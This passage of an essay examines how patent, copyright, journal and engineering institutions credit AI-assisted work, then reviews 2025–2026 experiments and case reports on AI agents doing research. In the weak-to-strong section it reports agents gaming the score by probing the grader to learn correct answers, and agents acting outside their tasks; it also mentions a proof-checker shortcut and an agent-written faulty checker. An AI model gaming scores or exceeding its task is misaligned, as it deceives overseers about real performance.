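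The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew all of this in November 2025. The *Pannu* factors compare people's contributions, and an AI system is not a person, so the USPTO reasoned that someone who works alone with AI has no joint inventor to be compared with. The examiner should simply consider whether that person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. In March 2026, the patent practitioners Garg and Chagoya Cortés still treated this text as current in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)* (2026).

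The guidance is probably the plainest official comparison of AI with older tools. In it, the USPTO calls AI systems "instruments" and likens them to laboratory equipment, computer software and research databases. But it supports the comparison with cases about help from people. An inventor may use the services and ideas of others without making them co-inventors, and in an 1853 case about the telegraph, the Supreme Court found that it made no difference whether Samuel Morse had learned what he needed from books or from talking to scientists. The USPTO accordingly accepts that an AI system may "generate ideas" and remain a tool. Since microscopes do not generate ideas, the USPTO must mean that AI systems and microscopes have the same legal status, not that they contribute equally.

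The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) write that the old and new guidance rest on the same court decisions. They attribute the change to a new administration, which wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. AI systems did not become less capable between February 2024 and November 2025, which is another reason not to treat the wording as a finding about what they can do.

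### Copyright and the camera

In 1884 the US Supreme Court considered whether a photograph can have an author. Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company had copied the picture and sold the prints. The company argued that a camera mechanically records whatever is in front of it. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the Court held that Sarony was the author because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. It declined to decide whether a more ordinary photograph would qualify, although later courts have protected quite casual ones. The ruling therefore supports treating people who decide what a picture will look like as authors, but not necessarily everyone who operates a machine that makes pictures.

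Lawyers on both sides of disputes over AI authorship now cite Sarony's case. When Thaler tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, he listed another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and himself as its owner. The US Copyright Office cited the case in refusing him.

A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Patricia Millett (2025) relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. Under the Act, authors own property, sign documents, have a nationality, form intentions, die and leave heirs, while machines appear only as things that people use. She added that none of these traits is essential on its own, since an author may have no children, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that qualified for copyright although the law forbade them to own it. But she concluded that the provisions,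 taken together, make sense only if authors are human.

Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine. The court did not consider this argument because he had not raised it in time. He had repeatedly told the Copyright Office that the AI system had generated the picture autonomously. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Court could still take up the human-authorship requirement in a later case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

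Most users of AI claim to be the author, so the Copyright Office has had to decide how much a prompt counts towards authorship. In a January 2025 report, it concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to make them its authors, at least with the systems then generally available. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the system determines how to express them. The report's example is a long prompt for a picture of a cat smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring, pose or expression, so the system filled these in, and it also added a human hand holding the newspaper. The Office took the same view of prompts revised many times, comparing each revision to another roll of the dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them.

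Jason Allen is challenging that view in court. He used more than 600 prompts in the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports that he relies on *Burrow-Giles* to argue that his use of AI was no different from using a camera. The US Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) replies that Allen supplied ideas and picked a favourite, and that his effort in doing so is irrelevant. The Office would have registered his later Photoshop changes if he had agreed to disclaim the generated image. It has registered thousands of works that people made with AI. The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement* (2026).

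The camera analogy fails for Allen if a photographer's choices determine the picture in a way that a prompt does not. This seems right for a studio portrait. Sarony arranged the draperies, and the camera recorded them where he had put them. Allen's prompt left details of the image unspecified, just as a request for a program might not say who may download an invoice. The Copyright Office's report also treats the variety of images that one prompt can produce as a sign of weak control. This argument is less convincing because, as with generated programs, the prompt would leave the same details unspecified even if the output never varied.

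Street photography is a better comparison for Allen. A photographer who catches a stranger's odd expression did not arrange it, and may have taken 600 pictures to get one good one. But the photographer chose where to stand and when to press the button, and those choices determined that particular picture, while Allen chose the picture after it existed. It is far from obvious that this difference justifies giving full protection to the snapshot and none to the generated image.

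### Journals and accountability

Scientific journals adopted rules on AI authorship within months of ChatGPT's release. *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and a model cannot be held accountable. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, gave the same reason and added that an AI system cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

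The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has the most detailed rule. An author must meet four conditions: contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data and their interpretation, help to draft or critically revise the text, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of the work. An AI agent that designs an experiment and writes up the results may well have done the work in the first two conditions, but it fails the accountability condition, as Zeilberger's computer Ekhad would. The rule also excludes some people who could be accountable, such as those who only provided general supervision of the research group.

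The journals do not accept AI as an author because software cannot take responsibility for a paper. That reason applies to any software, however much of the research it did, so the journals do not need an analogy with older tools. They ask authors to describe their use of AI in the paper, which in principle separates the record of who did what from the list of who is responsible for it.

*Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* (Dral, Nawaz and Ullah, August 2026) surveys 61 AI agent systems for computational chemistry, and was itself produced with the help of AI agents that the authors call the AI Dral Group. The agents are not listed as authors, but the author contributions statement credits them with assisting with the survey database, the intermediate drafts, the figures and the final polishing. It credits Pavlo Dral with building the database in its present form and writing the final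 manuscript. The methods section credits the agents with more, including assembling the survey, building the database and writing the intermediate versions. It also states that the authors directed and verified every step and "take full responsibility for the content".

Both descriptions could be accurate, since Dral may have rebuilt what the agents first built. But a reader who saw only the contributions statement would probably think the agents had done less. The disclosure is unusually full, and the paper also discloses that Dral co-founded the company behind one of the systems used. Even so, the statement follows a form journals designed to divide credit among people, and "assisted" can cover anything from polishing sentences to writing whole drafts.

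### Responsible charge

Engineering boards are more concerned with who supervised the work than with who had the idea. A licensed engineer who seals a plan certifies that she was in responsible charge of it. The model law that many US states follow defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Responsible Charge* adds that the engineer must take an active part "from conception to completion". Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists acts that show an engineer was in responsible charge, such as establishing the method, setting quality controls, reviewing the designs and correcting errors.

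NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has applied these ideas to both design software and AI. It considered computer-aided drafting and design (CADD) in a 1990 case, *Use Of Cadd System*, and AI almost 35 years later, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*.

| | The drafting case | The AI case |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineer did | Sealed plans that he, or people under his direction, had made with CADD | Had AI write a report and generate design documents, then checked the report thoroughly and the designs only briefly |
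| What the board compared the software to | A valuable tool that can turn into a crutch | Earlier design software, and an engineering intern |
| Checking required | Review "in some detail" | At least as much scrutiny as human work, with the engineer setting constraints and challenging what comes back |
| Finding | Ethical | Partly ethical for the report, unethical for the designs |
| Telling the client | Not discussed | Not compulsory, but advisable when AI played a large part |

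The drafting case is the closest thing to an official source for the saying that an engineer who uses CAD is still the engineer, but the board based its reasoning on how engineers supervise people. In 1986 it had considered a chief engineer who sealed his staff's plans without checking them in detail, because his firm had too many projects and he trusted the staff. The board called this unethical, and its strict reading of the code seemed to require an engineer to do all the work personally. Many engineers objected that nobody practised that way. The board used the drafting case to relax the rule, so that an engineer could seal plans made by others, or with a computer, after reviewing them in some detail. It also warned that an engineer might be tempted to adopt a computer's solution that he had neither prepared nor fully understood, a warning that fits an AI agent much better than a drafting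 program.

In the AI case, the engineer's usual reviewer had retired, and the engineer was using a new program for the first time. The client found misaligned dimensions in the generated plans, which also lacked safety features required by local regulations. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge over the program and its output, though it did not object to using AI to draft the plans. The report was accurate and well checked, but the engineer had uploaded the client's confidential information without permission and left out technical citations.

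The board was less sure about credit. In its discussion, it treated the program as a contributor, saying that AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that the duty to credit others for engineering work therefore called for disclosure. But it formally concluded that the engineer had no obligation to disclose the use of AI, as with other design software. The engineer is responsible under both views.

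State boards also call AI a tool, but they draw different conclusions about engineers' duties. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) concludes that existing rules are adequate and tells engineers to review AI output as they would the output of any other software. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which require engineers to be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. This is much stricter, because an engineer could check an unfamiliar shape by analysing its stresses in ordinary software without being able to say how she would have arrived at it. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and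 Surveying* (2026), the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent its licensees a national position statement without adopting it as a rule. That statement falls between the Texas and North Carolina positions, calling for independent checks and documented assumptions.

### One design under four tests

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to find a lighter pump bracket that will survive ten years of vibration. The agent picks an alloy, tries several hundred shapes in a simulator, and returns drawings and a report for a hollow, ribbed design unlike anything she had considered. She recalculates the stresses with separate software, has a laboratory vibration-test a prototype, rewrites part of the report and signs it. The last column of the table gives the likely result if she had instead only typed a one-line request, glanced at the drawings and signed.

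| Test | What the person must have done | The engineer who checked | The engineer who only glanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Conceived the particular solution | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
| Copyright in the drawings and report | Controlled the expression | Only the parts she wrote or redrew | Nothing |
| Journal authorship | Contributed substantially, worked on the text, approved it and accepted accountability | Probably yes | No |
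| Responsible charge | Directed the work and reviewed it | Depends on her part in it before the final check | No |

The patent result is doubtful because she started with only a goal. After reading the agent's report, she could describe every feature of the bracket precisely, which is how an inventor proves conception. But if a colleague had given her the same report, the colleague would be the inventor. The USPTO's guidance covers a person who conceived the invention with help from AI, but does not explain what follows if the AI supplied the whole idea. It repeats an older rule that someone who recognises that a plant is unique and propagates it must also have contributed to creating it to count as its inventor. If courts applied this rule to the bracket, recognising a good design would not be enough. In practice, the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors,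 so she would probably get her patent, though a competitor could later challenge it in court.

Whether she was in responsible charge depends on which of NSPE's statements one follows. Her checks easily meet the drafting case's requirement of review "in some detail." Under the definition that the board quoted in the AI case, reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them does not count unless the engineer was also involved in the design process. She would be safer if she had set the limits on material and shape, looked at the early candidates, and made the agent justify its choice of alloy. Failing the test would not release her from responsibility for the bracket if it broke, and she would also answer for having sealed the design improperly.

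### Why a ruling that AI is a tool does not measure its contribution

The agent did the same work in both versions of the bracket case and in all four rows of the table, yet the results range from full authorship to none. They differ because these institutions assign rights and liabilities to people. Patents and copyrights are property, which needs an owner, and a byline or seal identifies someone who can answer questions or lose a licence.

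Such a ruling is therefore not evidence that AI contributed little. In the clearest example, Thaler maintained that the Creativity Machine had made his picture without any creative contribution from him. The court decided the case on that basis and still ruled that the machine was not the author. Similarly, the married women in Judge Millett's opinion had undoubtedly written their books, but the law denied them ownership. The USPTO also excludes AI systems from inventorship "regardless of their sophistication".

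The tests that institutions apply to people seem to be sensible ways to find out who controlled the work, because conception, control over expression and responsible charge all depend on how much a person decided. When the Copyright Office argues that Allen did not control his image, or NSPE finds that an engineer did not maintain responsible charge, that is some evidence that the software determined much of the result. If a court examined the facts and found that a person had conceived an invention, that would be good evidence that she supplied the method. But institutions don't examine who decided what when they find that a machine is ineligible, and the slogan "AI is a tool" usually comes from findings of that kind.

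The tests are hardest to apply when a person has given the AI only a one-line prompt, because there may be nobody who passes. The pump bracket could be new, useful and safe and still have no inventor. Patent offices and courts could then either refuse protection to a good invention or reward the person who first read the answer. Under the ICMJE's rule, a paper that an AI agent produced from a single sentence might have no qualified author, even if somebody were willing to vouch for every word. Engineering boards have the easiest problem to solve, since they can tell the engineer to do more of the work before she seals it.

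Owners can also avoid the problem by describing the work differently. Thaler lost in several courts after insisting that his machines had worked on their own, and the UK judges hinted that he might have won by calling DABUS a tool. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the copyright ruling but expects its practical effect to be "thin". Anyone who wants a patent or a copyright now has a reason to emphasise the human's part and play down the AI's. The USPTO presumes that the named inventors are correct, and the Copyright Office relies on what applicants submit, so patents and registrations are poor records of how much an AI system did.

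## Tests and case reports: who supplied the goal, the method and the judgement

An experiment can show an AI system's contribution more clearly than a patent or a byline can, because the experimenters can record what people supplied before the run and what they did during it. Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, mostly on AI research itself. Companies also announced a few striking discoveries, but readers have to piece together the human contribution to those from published accounts.

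### Research with a score

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

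As in topology optimisation, people set the goal and the measure of success and left the method to the machine. But an optimiser can only adjust quantities that people have defined, while Claude could rewrite the code in any way that passed the checks. The figure of 52 depends heavily on how much the starting code could be improved, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup in real training. The rise from 3 to 52 is better evidence, because every model started from the same code. The test does not show whether a model would have noticed that this code was worth speeding up.

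In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a project that gave agents an open research question. Safety researchers want to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They study a small version of the problem, in which a strong language model learns from the answers of a weak one, some of which are wrong. The aim is to train the strong model so that it ends up much better than its teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

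$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *c* is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers, and *s* is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from the weak model. If *w* were 60% and *c* were 80%, a method that got the strong model to 70% would have recovered half the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, running for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The 23% reflects only known methods, and the two researchers might have recovered more that week by inventing new ones. The agents also started with working versions of the researchers' methods and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. But nobody told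 them what to build, and they succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

People supplied a little of the method by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these hints the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the human researchers. More detailed guidance made things worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing could not try a small experiment first.

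The researchers' judgement mattered most when the agents cheated. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Other agents used the scoring system to find out the correct answers. An agent could submit its predictions, change one of them and submit again, and the change in the score would tell it which version was right. It did this for the questions it was least sure about. Wen and colleagues had foreseen none of these tricks, and they disqualified the entries that used them. (Agents in 2026 also took actions outside their tasks that nobody had directed, which design software does not do.)

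People set the direction of this project, built the datasets, removed obvious loopholes from them, and decided which high scores were real. "When AI builds itself" is therefore too generous to the agents when it states that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played".

The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics tasks and 47% on coding tasks, none of which the agents had used to develop it. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic also tried a method on its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4 and gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls that method the agents' most effective, but the technical report by Wen and colleagues identifies it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, while another had recovered 93%. The Sonnet 4 result is therefore weaker evidence against the agents' best work than it first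 seems. It still fits the researchers' view that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

Anthropic had picked this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most safety problems lack. The same is true of a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce known faults such as deception and flattery. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and on average the agents overtook the best of these proposals after six hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas while the researchers proposed theirs only once. The more informative finding is that agents that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than agents that did not, so the experts'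 help with the method seems to have added little.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 when its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had gone in an unhelpful direction. Various models were given the session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

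These moments were ones in which the researcher had done badly, so a win rate above half does not mean that the model has better judgement overall. In a footnote, Anthropic describes the same test on 127 moments in which the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. The two figures allow a rough calculation. If a share *f* of all moments were like the first set and the rest were like the second, the model would win half of all comparisons when

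$$0.64f + 0.20(1-f) = 0.5$$

which gives an *f* of about 0.68. Researchers would have to be going astray about two-thirds of the time for the model's advice to be as good as their own choices. Most real moments probably lie between the two extremes, so the calculation only shows how much the headline figure depends on the selection.

The improvement from 51% to 64% does not have this problem, because both models were tested on the same moments. But there were only 129 moments, so each percentage could be off by eight or nine points. The test leaves out a harder part of judgement, noticing that an investigation has gone wrong, because Anthropic had already found the moments. Nobody carried out the suggested steps to see whether they worked.

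### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that no program could grade. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables meets data of a new kind. The papers were not yet online, so the agents could not look up the answers.

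The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing credits, and full web access. For each paper, one of its original authors then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got 2 and the paper on tables got 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for more readable prose. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

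The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and resembled those the original authors started with. But the agents tested these on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course again, though it had 110 hours left. It concluded that no detector of the required kind could exist, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

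The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds and raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both spent less than half of their $3,000. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software failed in a similar way, although that agent did find real data of the right kind. It spent all its money in just over two days.

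Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. No human team worked under the same six-day limit, so we cannot tell how people would have scored. Kapoor and Narayanan, who describe AI as normal technology, both belong to the core team. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Bias alone probably does not explain scores this low, but a less sceptical team might have picked questions that suited the agents better. Team members also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or simply reasoned badly.

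Other tests had mixed results. The best agent averaged only 21.5 points on *ResearchClawBench* (2026), whose 40 tasks require systems to rediscover results in ten sciences. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) is more favourable. An automatic reviewer gave 39 papers by Anthropic's agent Claude Code an average of 5.45, compared with 5.34 for rejected human papers and 5.59 for accepted ones at another AI conference. But the gap between rejected and accepted papers is only a quarter of a point, so the reviewer's scores are a poor measure of quality. The reviewer seems to be the same Stanford tool that Kirgis and colleagues found the most lenient of those they tried.

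### A bound on the zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. It equals zero at infinitely many points. Mathematicians completely understand one regular set of these zeros, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others lie on a single line. Nobody has proved this, but by 2020 mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do.

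In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude did not prove the hypothesis but raised the proven share to 67.2%. Scientific American reports that the model quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to this related problem. The staff member supplied a goal, and the model replaced it with a narrower one that it could reach.

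People contributed slightly more than a single request. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that after a first run failed, staff told Claude to "believe in yourself". The successful run took about a day and a half and used about 60 subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and directs. The encouragement contained no mathematics, but a person used a little judgement in deciding to try again after the failure.

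Anthropic published the proof, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, under Claude's name, a byline that most journals would refuse. Most of the human contribution came through the literature. The fraction two-thirds comes from the mathematician Hugh Montgomery, who showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least this share of the zeros are simple, meaning not repeated. The new proof uses the same facts about prime numbers as Montgomery's and reaches the same fraction without assuming the hypothesis. As with human mathematicians, relying on earlier work is no reason to deny the model credit for the step it added.

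One published transcript gives some idea of where the new step came from. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) follows a subagent through three and a half hours of work on the night of 3 August. The instance of Claude in charge of the run had told it to develop a particular idea for limiting how many zeros lie off the line. The subagent found that the idea did not work, then claimed a result by using the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed to change direction in this way. However, Anthropic chose which transcript to annotate and publish.

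Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied the proof and wrote a shorter version for experts, and Claude produced a version that a proof checker could verify. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that the mathematician Youness Lamzouri later reached the same bounds by a different method. This is about the closest mathematics comes to replication, and it makes the result the best confirmed of these discoveries.

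In another project that month, Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had finished a machine-checked version. Anthropic reports that the agents worked for 11 days, while people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, occasionally commented on priorities and offered encouragement. The main ideas already existed on paper, but the agents had to plan a very large piece of work. People had to check only that the one-line statement expressed the theorem correctly.

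### The Navier–Stokes claim, and an enzyme

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that some quantity in the solution becomes infinite after a finite time. This question is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had proved in 88 hours that blowup can happen if a smooth outside force drives the fluid. "The Navier–Stokes problem" usually means the version without such a force. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

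Others were close to the same result. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to produce blowup with a rough force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent about a year extending it to smooth forces, with help from Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. By mid-August they had proofs for two related systems of equations, and they posted these proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after word of their progress reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from what he typed into Codex.

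Both statements could be true, because news of Buckmaster's progress could have helped in ways other than through his prompts. Someone who hears that a famous problem is close to a solution learns that it is worth assigning ten thousand agents to it, even without hearing any of the mathematics, and that would be a contribution to the goal. The method might also owe something to people, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa made their approach public in 2023 and a later model could have learned it. Both possibilities make it harder to say that the agents found the proof independently, though neither would make the proof less correct.

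Lean checked the proof in a further 17 hours, and the Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled". But according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report by late September. Two papers by other researchers had examined the construction, but both took the proof as given. Part of the remaining work is to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one OpenAI announced. A mismatch is a real risk when models write proofs. In one research swarm, a large group of agents working together, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof.

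A dispute about earlier work also arose in biology after Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If so, people supplied the subject and at least some of the evidence. The word "helped" would then be fair, but the case would provide little evidence about whether an AI system can find a promising subject by itself.

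### Forty-five papers waiting for review

The swarms that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran had more freedom than any of these agents. Each run began with a description of a topic or a whole field, a collection of papers, some software, and an instruction to make correct, useful progress and not stop. Topics included mixed-integer nonlinear programming, a branch of optimisation, and the thermodynamics of molecules. The agents chose their own problems. Their supervisors chose the fields, restarted the runs, decided when to ask for papers, and made general requests about relevance and presentation, but they supplied no scientific ideas and corrected no results.

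Within a few weeks the agents had produced enough material for 45 potential papers in five theoretical areas, plus eight proposals for laboratory experiments in a sixth. Twenty-two of the papers were complete drafts, 14 were only notes, and the other nine were covered in a single long document. The agents ran on four subscriptions that cost $800 a month in total. The same use would have cost more than $15,000 at the companies' prices per unit of text.

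Most of this output is still unreviewed. Checking all 53 items at three working days each would take one person more than seven months, and three days is short for a careful check of a long mathematical paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. They say they expect most of the rest to be sound work of ordinary importance but have not established this.

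Checking a random sample of the 45 potential papers could miss serious errors. If ten of the 45 were seriously wrong, a check of ten papers would have about a 6% chance of finding none of them. Checkers would also have to judge whether each result is new and useful, which can take longer than checking a proof.

Agents can do some of the reviewing. In one project they reported lower bounds for 269 of 289 test problems, each with a certificate that a separate program could check. Another agent later found that the checking program was accepting steps it should have rejected. After repairs and a new run, the number fell to 203. But agents had written both the results and the faulty checker, which shows why their approval is hard to interpret. In a study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, nine AI judges made the same errors so often that together they were worth about two independent judges.

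The backlog extends beyond one university. A survey of 637 American and British scientists found that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

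### Why some agents changed course and others did not

The evidence conflicts most on method. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment stuck to a failing approach for days, while those working on the zeta function and on weak-to-strong training kept finding new approaches.

One likely reason is feedback. An agent soon finds out if a proof has a gap or a training method doesn't raise the score, but it is much harder to tell whether an experiment on personas is interesting enough for a conference. Results from ScientistTwo, a Google system, support this explanation. It used Claude Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments, as Kirgis and colleagues did, but its problems came with programs that scored the results. It improved on the published method in 86 of 107 cases, and human reviewers judged a selection of its papers to be as good as accepted ones. However, most of this evidence comes from the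 people who built the system, and its tasks differed from those used by Kirgis and colleagues.

Better models could also explain the difference. The zeta result came from a research model that Anthropic had not released, and Gusev and Bernal Neira mostly used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both newer than the models that failed. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Fable 5.1 53% and Astra 65%, although the developers reported the last two figures. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that a failure is evidence only about the model that failed. This is a reasonable warning against relying on old results, but it would be just as wrong to assume that a newer model has overcome a particular weakness before anyone has repeated the test.

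Their own backlog could help decide between the two explanations. Their agents had no score to maximise and had to judge for themselves which problems were worth solving. If experts found that most of the 45 papers were correct, new and useful, clear feedback would matter less than the NeurIPS experiment suggests. If many were correct but pointless, that would fit the pattern Kirgis and colleagues found.

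### How publicity selects the cases

The conflict also arises partly because people hear about only some of the results. If agents attempted 200 famous problems and had a 1% chance of solving each, they would have an 87% chance of solving at least one. That success would make the news, but most of the failures would not. Even a very impressive discovery therefore shows that a system *can* do something, but gives almost no idea of how often it does.

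Some projects report each stage of selection. One system found about 6,500 candidate problems in 51,000 papers and selected 77 results by automatic grading. Experts reviewed only 15 of those, and one of the results later turned out to be already known. Published AI papers are also a selective sample, since a company can submit many and announce only the ones that reviewers accept, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. According to accounts they cite, two earlier tests of reviewing at NeurIPS found that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

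Test problems are also selected. Anthropic chose a safety problem that suited agents, and Kirgis and colleagues chose questions they considered demanding. But a test has a known number of attempts, and its designers usually describe how they chose the questions. The tests are therefore better evidence of how reliable agents are, though the discoveries are better evidence of the most that agents can do.

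In both the tests and the case reports, agents did almost all of the execution in every case that required it, and people still set at least the general direction. Who supplied the judgement varied most, and agents look strongest where a score or a proof checker did most of the judging.

| Test or case | Goal | Method | Execution | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-code task | People | Agent | Agent | Automatic timing and correctness checks |
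| Weak-to-strong project | People | Agents, from vague starting points that people assigned | Agents | Automatic score, with people disqualifying cheats |
| Next steps at 129 moments | People | People up to the chosen moment, then one suggestion from a model | Nobody carried out the suggestion | Another copy of Claude |
| Two NeurIPS questions | People | Agents | Agents, with three interventions | Agents during the run, then one of each paper's original authors |
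| Zeta-function bound | A person named the hypothesis, the model chose a narrower question | Agents, building on Montgomery's work | Agents | Proof checker and mathematicians |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | People | Mathematicians for the known proof, agents for the translation | Agents | Proof checker |
| Navier–Stokes claim | OpenAI, possibly prompted by news of others' progress | Agents, with the origin of the ideas in dispute | Agents | Proof checker, with mathematicians' review unfinished |
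| Swarms in six areas | People chose the areas, agents chose the problems | Agents | Agents | Mostly agents and proof checkers, with people's review unfinished |

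## Laboratories' own figures: the share of work done by AI and the speed of progress

AI companies also keep figures on their everyday research, which should be more typical than tests and published discoveries. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In September 2026 the company added that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These shares alone are not enough to conclude that AI now does most of the programming and a quarter of the research, or that progress is speeding up to match.

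### What a share of the code counts

Compilers have written nearly all machine code for decades, so the share of code a tool writes means little unless we know which decisions the tool also makes. By that standard, Claude's 80% share is more significant than a compiler's larger one. Anthropic reports that its engineers can give Claude an underspecified problem, and that people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. A count of lines would barely reflect this work, since changing a setting may take only one line.

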